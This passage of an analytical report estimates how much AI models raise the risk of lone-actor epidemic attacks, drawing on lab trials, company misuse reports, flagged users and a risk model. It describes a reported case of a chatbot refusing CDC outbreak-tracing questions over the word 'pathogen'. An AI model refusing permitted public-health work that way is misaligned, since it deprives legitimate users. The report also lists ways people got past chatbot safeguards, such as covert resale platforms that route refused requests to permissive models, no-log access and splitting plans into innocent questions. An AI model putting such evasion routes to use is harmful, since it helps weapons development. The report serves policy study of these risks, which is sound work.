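Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have what they need to turn published viral genomes into a working virus. Matt Sharkey of the RAND Corporation estimated that 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities do. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, estimated 40 to 70. Each started with a large group and removed the people who lacked something essential.

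| | Sharkey | Montague |
|---|---|---|
| Starting group | About 100,000 academics and doctoral students in the life sciences | 400,000 to 700,000 people, including industry scientists and technicians |
| Equipment | 20–30% can use what they would need | 1 laboratory in 10 has it |
| Knowledge | About a third would work out the method from published research | 1 person in 10 knows how to do the hardest stage |
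| Secrecy | Not considered | 1 person in 100 could work unobserved for long enough |
| Result | 6,000 to 10,000 | 40 to 70 |

Sharkey also assumed that only 75% of his starting group had the basic laboratory technique. His result seems to omit this adjustment, which would lower the range to between 5,000 and 7,500. But he thought that counting people in the private sector could raise the total by half or even triple it.

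The two experts disagreed about how difficult the hardest stage is, and about whether anyone would notice a colleague using a laboratory at night for a private project. The second disagreement explains most of the gap between Montague's estimate of dozens and Sharkey's of thousands. Without the secrecy filter, Montague's estimate would be 4,000 to 7,000, close to Sharkey's. How well colleagues supervise each other has little to do with biology, and laboratories could check it.

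These estimates weaken the common argument that attacks are extremely rare because few people with the skills want to carry them out. The United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, and Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". That is surely true, but if Sharkey or Montague is right, most people with these doctorates couldn't carry out an attack anyway. Suppose the capable people were as dangerous as airline pilots, at 0.33 attempts per million person-years. A group of 10,000 would make one attempt every 300 years, and a group of 70 one every 43,000 years. The lack of attacks by American virologists is therefore almost no evidence about whether they are more peaceful than pilots.

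AI acts mainly on the knowledge filter. If it gave the missing knowledge to everyone who passed the other filters, Sharkey's figure would triple and Montague's would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700. AI would not supply laboratory equipment or remove supervision. A much larger increase would require people to succeed outside existing laboratories, with equipment they had bought themselves.

Righetti's survey suggests that this may be possible even without much help from AI. Its median estimate was that a science or engineering graduate would have a 7% chance of making a virus after a year of work. About 21 million Americans have such a degree and can afford the equipment, so by that estimate about 1.5 million would succeed if they all tried. Sharkey and Montague's figure of 70 counts people who have the skills and the laboratory now, while the survey asked who could learn. That difference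 alone can't explain such a large gap, which shows how little agreement there is about how well the difficulty of making a virus protects us.

### Novices in the laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI widens the group comes from a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, including Righetti as a senior author, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience for the trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. The researchers gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with the models' filters for dangerous topics switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

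Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and had a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions beyond safety training. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
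| Completed the task of growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Same task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The advantage in growing cells just missed statistical significance for the whole group but was significant among people who attended regularly. People with AI also completed that task about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

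So few people finished that Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range allows for a slight hindrance or a substantial benefit, but makes a large multiple unlikely. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task in a sequence would be a mistake, because the same model gives a ratio of only 1.3 for the three core tasks together, also with a wide interval.

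Experts had expected AI to help much more than it did. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with excellent forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The trial's researchers had planned for an even larger difference. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a huge effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

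The success rate without AI matters as much as the comparison. The trial lasted 156 hours per person, about a month of full-time work, which is the minimum that counts as an attempt at an epidemic attack. In that time, about one novice in fifteen completed the core tasks with neither AI nor a teacher. But the researchers had bought the materials, set up the laboratory and simplified some of the work. An attacker would have none of this help and, unlike the novices, would have to hide the work and connect the tasks into one continuous process.

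### Does practical skill still protect us?

On one reading, the trial shows that a novice's main problem is practical skill, which a chatbot can't supply. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells. A trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory also found no statistically significant benefit from AI, though it had only about ten participants (Romero-Severson et al., 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*).

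AI helped novices much more in tests done on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, asked 57 novices to answer difficult biology questions and solve problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models dated from about the same time as those in the laboratory trial, so better technology can't explain the gap between 4.2 here and 1.4 in that trial. The obvious difference is that this study involved no laboratory work.

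But a score four times higher can still be low. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that, on a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 28% and experts 22%, while the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61%. The novices still got most questions wrong, and would have done better by copying the model's answers. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad will often ask the wrong question or accept the wrong answer.

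The competing interpretation is that the AI models of 2025 were not good enough, so the trial is already out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalyzed the trial's records for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They looked at a task in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

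The laboratory notebooks were evidence against this. Many of the 56 requested the right materials along with wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt and so could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. Bad advice from the models caused many of the failures. If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12.

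This probably overstates the benefit, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. It also concerns only one task. But it shows that part of the apparent lack of practical skill was a lack of correct information, which newer models can reduce. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

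Developers have since released several generations of models. A November 2026 newsletter, Zvi's *AI #195*, lists Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra among the latest. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using any model from 2026. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November, introduces a test in which AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI reports that its recent models have improved from one to the next but still have weaknesses. Tests like this can show whether AI gives better advice, but they can't show whether a novice is able to follow it.

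The evidence only partly fits each reading. Practical skill was an obstacle in 2025, because most people who had chosen the right materials and method still failed, but it was a smaller obstacle than the headline result suggested. A repeat of the trial with current models would probably find a larger benefit than 1.4 times, but there is no good basis for saying how much larger.

### What AI companies have concluded

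AI companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise stronger safeguards for models that reach them. An important threshold for biology is whether a model could substantially help someone with only basic scientific training make a biological weapon. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule this out, according to Hindustan Times. That doesn't mean they found that their models could provide such help.

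Amodei goes further, writing that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested its models might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. The trial by Hong and colleagues is compatible with a doubling of the chance of completing a typical laboratory task, but a tripling is outside its interval. Amodei also thinks models are approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a degree in another science through the whole process.

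Other statements have been similarly cautious. Transformer reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In early 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 needed no safeguards beyond those already applied, but said it wasn't sure how test results translated into real-world help. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the company's threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons, which makes its judgements before and after the change harder to compare.

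In October 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. It wrote in the application that its most capable models had demonstrated capabilities that could provide "meaningful assistance" to people developing weapons, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026). Companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in such a document, so the statement shows that Anthropic considers the danger real, but it doesn't show how large the danger is.

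AI may help people with some training more than it helps novices. In a trial described in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a biological catastrophe. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet scored 0.37, though reviewers judged that even the best plan would not have fully worked. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were also more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices.

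If they are right, AI will first extend the skill to people such as graduate students, technicians and biologists from other specialties. Most of these people also have careers and stable lives, so their motives should resemble those of the specialists. Their supervisors and colleagues could also notice what they were doing. The change that Amodei fears most, in which a disturbed loner gains a virologist's ability, would come later. No one seems to have tested in a laboratory how much AI helps people with some training, although AI is most likely to increase ability in this group first.

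### Ability without patience

Amodei says the best objection to his argument is that the people who would gain most from AI may not use it for a biological attack. Such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people and doesn't match the military fantasies of many violent men. It might also take months, and most disturbed loners may not have the patience. He still calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives can change and only one person who wants to kill as many people as possible has to succeed. He does not expect an attack as soon as one becomes possible, but thinks the risk adds up over millions of people and several years.

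His example of patient attackers is the hijackers of September 2001. An organisation chose them, paid them and kept them committed, so their patience isn't evidence that a loner would be patient too. Patience is also part of what separates Amodei's biologist from his loner. A doctorate takes years of failed experiments, and someone who can't tolerate those is unlikely to tolerate them for an attack. To close that gap, AI would have to shorten the work as well as explain it, because Righetti estimates that only about one in twelve of those who put in a month would last a year.

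In the laboratory trial, novices who had AI became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. This is only weak evidence about attackers, because the participants were paid volunteers and a committed attacker might persist for longer. But if would-be attackers reacted in the same way, more people might start because they expected AI to help, and many of them might then give up because of its mistakes. Better models would make fewer mistakes, which would remove one reason to give up.

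## What do AI companies' records show about would-be attackers?

AI companies' records could reveal interest in attacking that never leads to an attempt. Someone who spends an evening wondering how to poison a rival and then loses interest doesn't appear in any database of terrorism or crime, but if they asked a chatbot, the company that runs it may have a record of the conversation. Such records could also show how long people keep asking, which would help measure perseverance. So far, the public has seen only a handful of cases and one vague total.

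### From a flagged conversation to a police report

Staff can't read every conversation, so companies use software to pick out suspicious ones. Anthropic lists real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls and threat intelligence among its defences. A classifier is a program that flags text likely to be dangerous, and it can block an exchange as it happens. Offline monitoring checks for problems afterwards. Investigators then examine the most worrying accounts, and the company decides whether to close them.

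Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes one investigation. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Staff reviewed the request and investigated further because the work would take place at a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of biologists covert access to Anthropic's Claude models from countries where the company doesn't offer them. Anthropic banned the accounts and told government authorities and other AI companies, but the operator was back within days.

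Many bans never lead to a police report. OpenAI says it reports a conversation when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. US law doesn't generally require AI companies to report such requests.

Flags, bans and police reports measure different things, so a count of one can't be used as a count of another. A flag depends on what someone typed, a ban on whether it broke the company's rules, and a police report on how dangerous the company thought the person was. Anthropic has analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for computer misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but its September report gives examples of biological misuse instead of a total.

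### The Wall Street Journal's investigation

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) describes the newspaper's sources as current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and researchers. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of ChatGPT's answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not alert the authorities.

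OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can detect and disrupt attempts to get dangerous biological information. It also said it reports credible threats to the police. A spokesperson added that its safeguards had become "significantly stronger", according to the South Korean newspaper Herald Business.

If OpenAI followed its own rule, it judged that none of these users posed an imminent and credible danger. This is some evidence about their motives, but outsiders can't check it because the conversations are private. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian account of the investigation, describes a user who asked a chatbot about ricin, received a detailed answer and then spoke of wanting to kill his or her parents. If that user was among those OpenAI banned without telling the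 police, its decision not to report the others is little reassurance. But wanting to kill two particular people is much closer to an ordinary poisoning than to bioterrorism.

Such questions surged after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). People may have become more interested as the answers improved, much as al-Qaeda took up biology after hearing that the work was easy. But the surge may also reflect closer monitoring, which would find more users even if nobody's behaviour changed. OpenAI had reason to watch more closely. That summer it classed its new model, GPT-5, as high-risk because it could help people with little education create biological hazards, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

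### Anthropic's five biological cases

Anthropic's September report covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five biological cases. Anthropic says it knows of no other company that has published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons.

| Research | Who used Claude | What is known about the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus | Biologists using a covert platform, with work planned at a military institute | Could serve vaccine research or make the virus more dangerous |
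| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A researcher at a credible institution | Could help detect natural pandemic strains or help create one |
| How poxviruses evade immunity | One customer of a reseller with more than a dozen | The application focused on weakening the virus |
| Venom toxins | A state-supported researcher | An explicit aim of finding painkillers and other medicines |
| Redesigned toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Mostly described as medical, but the researcher kept the toxins' identities vague |

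All of these people were working scientists, and Anthropic says it is not claiming that they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries partly because naming them could put them in danger. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that users don't announce "in a comic book kind of way" that they want to kill everybody (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

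Anthropic worries mainly about the states behind the research. A scientist can also contribute to a weapon without wanting one. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. If something similar is happening now, the officials directing the programme have the motive, and a chatbot's records of the scientists' questions would contain little evidence of it.

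The scientists' secrecy is weak evidence of bad intent. They used false identities, foreign servers and resellers, but scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve have to hide their location to use Claude, even for cancer research. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The request to keep the toxins' identities vague is more suspicious because it concerned progress reports and would not have helped anyone get past a regional block, but a researcher might do the same to protect a commercial or state secret.

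Claude's contribution varied. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks, but could use only the weakest models because classifiers blocked this kind of work on stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that the help was limited and mostly clerical. By contrast, the poxvirus researcher used a recent model, Opus 5, to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis and experimental design. The classifiers allowed this because the work was about weakening a virus.

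None of the five cases involves a lone actor with a grievance, but such people may still be asking AI models for help. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity rather than typical misuse, so an angry teenager's one crude question about ricin would not have qualified.

### Reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024 and had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks by October 2025, according to Dataconomy's *This is the kind of request that gets you banned by OpenAI* (2025). The cases it publicises are often scams or covert propaganda. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) describes a fake dating service that probably defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month, and a campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that tried to turn Americans against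 data centres. According to Anthropic, Google has published a report on attempts to copy AI models' abilities by training other models on their answers.

These reports concentrate on networks, which leave many connected accounts to find, so they are a poor source for counting individuals with violent ideas. OpenAI called the cases in an earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a "limited snapshot". Employees and others told a newspaper about the hundreds of people who asked about poisons and biological weapons, which is how the public learned of them.

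### A rough rate

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to the online reference work LIMSWiki. Dividing the flagged users by this number gives a rough rate:

*flagged users per million user-years = flagged users ÷ (millions of users × years)*

"Hundreds" could mean anything from about 200 to 900. The period is also uncertain, because Pearl says people asked the questions in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder says they have asked them since that summer.

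| Flagged users | Rate if they asked over a year | Rate if they asked over three months |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 0.56 | 2.2 |
| 900 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

ChatGPT had fewer users in 2025, so the true rates would be somewhat higher. Because most of the questions concerned poisons, the rates for biological weapons alone would be less than half as high.

Five hundred users in a year is one in 1.8 million, or 0.56 per million. That is somewhat higher than the rate at which airline pilots attempt murder-suicide (0.33) and about twenty times the American rate of vehicle attacks (0.027). It is still surprisingly low considering how little effort it takes to ask a question. Far more people than that must have been curious about poisons at some point, so OpenAI's staff evidently did not count everyone who asked about them.

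We can also compare the rate with Righetti's estimates of attempts. He counts about 0.01 recorded pursuits of a living agent per million person-years among people with science or engineering degrees, and his estimate based on extreme beliefs is 0.0005 attempts to cause an epidemic per million person-years. If everyone who made an attempt first asked ChatGPT and was flagged, about one flagged user in 56 would go on to an attempt by the first estimate, and one in 1,100 by the second. Both shares are believable, so we can't use the Journal's total to tell which estimate is more accurate. The populations also differ, since ChatGPT's users live all over the world and most don't have science degrees.

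### Why the rate sets no limit on motive

All of the flagged users could be harmless. With 900 million users, a system that wrongly flagged one person in a million would flag 900 innocent people. Students, novelists, worried parents, experts and people testing the chatbot's limits can all ask questions that look dangerous. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that in 2023 the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a deadly pathogen so that he could demonstrate the danger at a White House meeting. CybersecAsia reports that it is unclear whether similar questions to other companies' chatbots came from malicious users or from people testing the systems.

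The safeguards also affect legitimate users. Digi.no reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, had trouble using Claude to trace a virus outbreak on a cruise ship because the model refused questions containing the word "pathogen". Although a refusal is not a ban, this case shows how easily medical work can resemble misuse.

Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that testers, including the US Government Accountability Office in 2026, have obtained harmful answers from leading chatbots. These tests show that people can get such answers, but not whether they want to use them to cause harm.

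The flagged users could equally be a small fraction of the people with a motive. An attacker can consult a book, split a plan into innocent questions, use another company's chatbot or run an open-weight model on his own computer. Anthropic's cases show people doing several of these things. The operator of the covert platform programmed it to use a more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Some of its users reached Claude through services that keep no record of conversations, so investigators have little to examine. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to write software for attacking air defences also ran a separate model on an internal network.

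The total is weak evidence of how many users want to cause mass death, because OpenAI would ban 500 people in both of these invented examples. In the first, nobody who uses ChatGPT wants to cause mass death, and all 500 flagged users are harmless. In the second, 10,000 users want to cause mass death, 100 of them (1%) ask openly enough for OpenAI to notice, and the other 400 flagged users are harmless.

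The number of accounts can also differ from the number of people behind them. The account that produced the poxvirus application served more than a dozen unrelated customers, while a Russian team that Anthropic caught designing a drone swarm had nine accounts. Someone who opens a new account after a ban could also be counted twice.

The records should be better evidence about novices than about experts. Anthropic argues that users who talk openly of harm are often unsophisticated, since a skilled user can make the same work look like medicine. Amodei's disturbed loner is therefore more likely than a trained virologist to reveal his intent. Companies could learn more about such people by publishing how many returned after a refusal and how many were still asking a month later. The Journal's total counts someone who asks one question out of anger the same as someone who works on a plan for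 six weeks, but only the second could have attempted an epidemic attack as Righetti defines it.

### Which weapons did attackers choose?

Police and researchers have also documented AI use by people who carried out attacks or came close. These cases are few, but the motive is much clearer than in a flagged conversation. Breaking Defense mentions four, and Pearl adds a detail about Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. The case in India comes from the business magazine Inc., and the Yemeni one from Anthropic's September report.

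| Who | What they used AI for | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber in Las Vegas, January 2025 | Building the device | Explosives |
| School shooter in Canada, February 2026 | Allegedly consulted ChatGPT beforehand | Guns |
| Islamic State | Mostly propaganda, but also help with bombs and remote-controlled vehicles | Explosives |
| Boko Haram | Planning, repairing weapons, designing explosives and modifying motorcycles for jumps | Explosives and other conventional weapons |
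| Armed group in Yemen | Guidance software | Rockets and missiles |
| Doctor arrested in India, 2025 | Evidence of the plot was in his ChatGPT history | A toxin from beans |

Like the Palm Springs bomber, all of these people chose conventional weapons except the Indian doctor, who chose a toxin. No one in the table tried to start an epidemic. Attackers have long preferred weapons they understand, and these cases suggest that access to a chatbot hasn't yet changed that preference much.

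In most of these cases it isn't clear that AI made a difference. Pearl argues that a good book on motorcycling would probably have helped Boko Haram just as much. ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, more than a tenth of the world's population, so many attackers would have used it even if it didn't help them. The Yemeni group is stronger evidence that AI made a difference, because it used Claude in place of human software engineers. It test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. An epidemic attack would need that kind of persistence, but this group was organised and already had hardware and expertise.

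The Canadian case also shows that a flagged user can be dangerous. Eight people died in the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had already flagged and banned the shooter's account for violent content but did not alert the police at the time, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. Judging how well such a flag predicts an attack would require knowing how many other people OpenAI had banned for violent content and how many of them went on to attack someone. If OpenAI had banned 10,000 people and only the shooter attacked anyone, a flagged user would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attacker.

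The weapons in the table may also reflect how investigators find cases. After a bombing or a shooting, police search the attacker's phone and computer. They are unlikely to search the phone of someone who gave up on a biological plan, so the AI companies that hold the chat records may be the only ones able to count such people.

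## How likely is an AI-assisted epidemic attack?

Nobody can count would-be attackers directly, so anyone who wants to know how likely an epidemic attack is has to build an estimate from parts. Righetti has made one of the few public attempts. His model covers only lone actors and multiplies six factors:

*expected deaths per year = people × chance of laboratory success × chance of practical success × attempts per person per year × chance that a release starts an epidemic × deaths per epidemic*

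"People" means everyone who could afford the equipment. Laboratory success means making a known virus in good conditions, and its estimate already accounts for how soon most people give up. Practical success means managing the tasks outside the laboratory, such as avoiding the police. Multiplying the first three factors gives the number of people who could carry out an attack.

Righetti does the calculation separately for biologists with laboratory doctorates, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. To estimate the number of biologists, he starts with the roughly 2,600 relevant doctorates that American universities award each year. He includes only 16 years' worth, because the field used to be smaller and skills go out of date. He then assumes that 60% of these people could afford the equipment and multiplies by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. The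 result is about 87,000. He rounds this up to 100,000, then raises it to 150,000 after comparing it with private data.

| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Practical success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| People who could carry out an attack | 20,100 | 66,000 | 66,000 |
| Attempts per million person-years | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
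| Expected releases per year | 0.0060 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |

The summary of Righetti's report labels the third row as the share of attackers "caught or stopped", but the body presents these figures as success rates. The second reading makes more sense because the figure is higher for experts.

The last row adds up to 0.0087 releases a year, or one every 115 years. Righetti gives each release a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic is about 0.17%. He rounds up to 20% from 16%, which is the product of three guesses: a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one that could, and an 80% chance that it then spreads.

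Biologists with doctorates make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model but account for about 70% of the expected releases.

Righetti also ran 100,000 simulations in which every factor varied at random within its range, and the median result was 0.15% a year. The body of his report uses slightly lower success rates for non-specialists than the summary does, and with those rates the hand calculation gives about 0.16%.

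Righetti's figure of 2,000 expected deaths a year is also a median, but expected harm is an average. A few simulations that combine frequent attacks with a very deadly epidemic pull the average far above the median. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, the shape he assumes for many of his inputs, his interval of 146 to 35,000 deaths implies an average of about 8,000 a year.

### Adding AI

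Righetti then supposes that AI passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it enables an extra ten in every hundred science graduates to make a virus within three months. It also helps people write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9, whereas teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study. The scenario does not account for new safeguards. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models did not find a gain close to ten percentage points, so the scenario applies to better models.

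In the model, the chance of laboratory success doubles to 40% for biologists and rises to 11% for science graduates and 1% for others. The chance of practical success stays the same, because Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning would roughly offset the lower average ability of the people who newly succeed in the laboratory. He also doubles the attempt rate for both groups of non-specialists, since more people might try if they expected to succeed.

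| Annual chance of an epidemic from | Now | With AI, same attempt rates | With AI, non-specialists' rates doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates | 0.12% | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| Science graduates | 0.04% | 0.44% | 0.87% |
| Others | 0.01% | 0.13% | 0.26% |
| Total | 0.17% | 0.81% | 1.4% |

Nearly half of the increase comes from assuming that more non-specialists would attempt an attack. The median in Righetti's simulations is lower, at about 1.0% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.15% to almost 13%. If AI also helped attackers find more dangerous viruses, he estimates that the chance would rise only to 1.3%, but expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

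### Where the attempt rates come from

The attempt rate is the hardest of the six factors to estimate. Righetti compared four kinds of evidence, and the resulting estimates differ by several orders of magnitude.

| Evidence | Attempts per million person-years | How he treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded pursuits of biological agents | 0.01 for science graduates | A rough estimate |
| Other rare kinds of violence | 0.1 | A rough estimate |
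| Surveys of extreme beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | A lower bound |
| Survey of experts and forecasters | 1 to 100 for biologists, 0.01 to 100 for science graduates | An upper bound |

Righetti used his judgement, not a formula, to get from these figures to the ones in the model, and he gave the survey less weight than the rest. He chose 0.3 for biologists, with a 90% interval from 0.03 to 3. He chose 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for others, both with an interval from 0.003 to 0.3. Biologists get the highest rate because they are more aware that such an attack is possible and have more reason to expect success.

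The second row of the table assumes that attempts to start an epidemic are about as common as plots against American presidents, so it repeats the thirtyfold mistake in Righetti's main text. The correct figure is 0.0023. With the mistake corrected, only the survey supports a rate as high as 0.03 for science graduates, unless most attempts go unrecorded.

Righetti's own appendix gives a much lower estimate. It averages the evidence from past incidents and from beliefs to get a one in a billion chance that a given person makes a serious attempt in a given year. That is 0.001 per million person-years, a thirtieth of the model's rate for science graduates. The model applies its rates only to people who could succeed. They may be more inclined to try than the average person, but they would have to be far more inclined to explain the difference.

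The next table shows the results of Righetti's model with different attempt rates and everything else unchanged. The AI column again doubles the rates for non-specialists.

| Attempts per million person-years (biologists / science graduates / others) | Epidemics per century now | Epidemics per century with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's choice: 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.4 | 8 times |
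| Appendix rate for non-specialists: 0.3 / 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 2.4 times |
| Appendix rate for everyone: 0.001 / 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.06 | 18 times |
| Central survey answers: 10 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 4.3 | 14 | 3 times |

The present risk varies more than a thousandfold between the third and fourth rows. The effect of AI varies much less, but it depends heavily on how non-specialists compare with biologists. In the second row, hardly any non-specialists want to attack, so giving them the ability adds little risk. Most of the increase there comes from biologists who become better at attacks they could already attempt.

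### What other forecasters think

In March and April 2025, six experts and five forecasters with outstanding records reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. Righetti asked them to spend about five hours on this and paid each expert $1,000 and each forecaster $400. Their median estimate was 0.1% a year now (interval 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with AI (interval 0.1% to 3.3%). The abstract on the website of GovAI, the research organisation where Righetti works, gives 0.1% and 0.6% as his own conclusions.

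The reviewers had read a draft that included his figures, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than it seems. Although they agreed with him as a group, they also differed from each other, and on some factors one reviewer's entire range was above another's.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, polled 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, none of whom had seen the model. It asked them how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached various levels of ability or if governments and companies adopted various safeguards. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory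 problems.

These figures are not directly comparable with Righetti's. The institute's question requires ten times as many deaths, which should make the answer lower, but it also covers organised groups and states, which should make it higher.

The same survey asked what share of people would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to start an epidemic. For biologists with doctorates, the central answer was one in 100,000, with a range of one in 30,000 to one in 30 million. For non-specialists, the range was one in 100,000 to one in 100 million. Two people answered one in a thousand, and Righetti suspects that some had misread the question. Respondents also split into two groups on whether any known virus design could cause an epidemic.

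The experts' central answers don't fit together well. Combined with Righetti's other factors, they imply 4.3 epidemics a century from lone actors, but the median expert's forecast of 0.3% a year implies only 0.3 a century from all actors. Either the experts expected far more attempts to fail than Righetti does, or they did not think of their answers as parts of one calculation.

Parry and colleagues later showed forecasters the results of the 2025 laboratory trial. Most slightly lowered their forecasts for 2028, and the forecasts moved closer together, though the forecasters had also seen one another's answers. They expected a human-caused epidemic to become only twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They evidently think that something besides laboratory skill holds most attackers back.

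All these groups expect AI to multiply the risk by a similar amount: seven for Righetti, six for his reviewers and five for the institute's experts. But their estimates are not independent, because Righetti used the institute's survey to set his inputs, and the institute chose his five forecasters from among those who had answered the survey well.

### Chains and waiting times

Righetti built partly on Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain, in which an attacker's chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each step.

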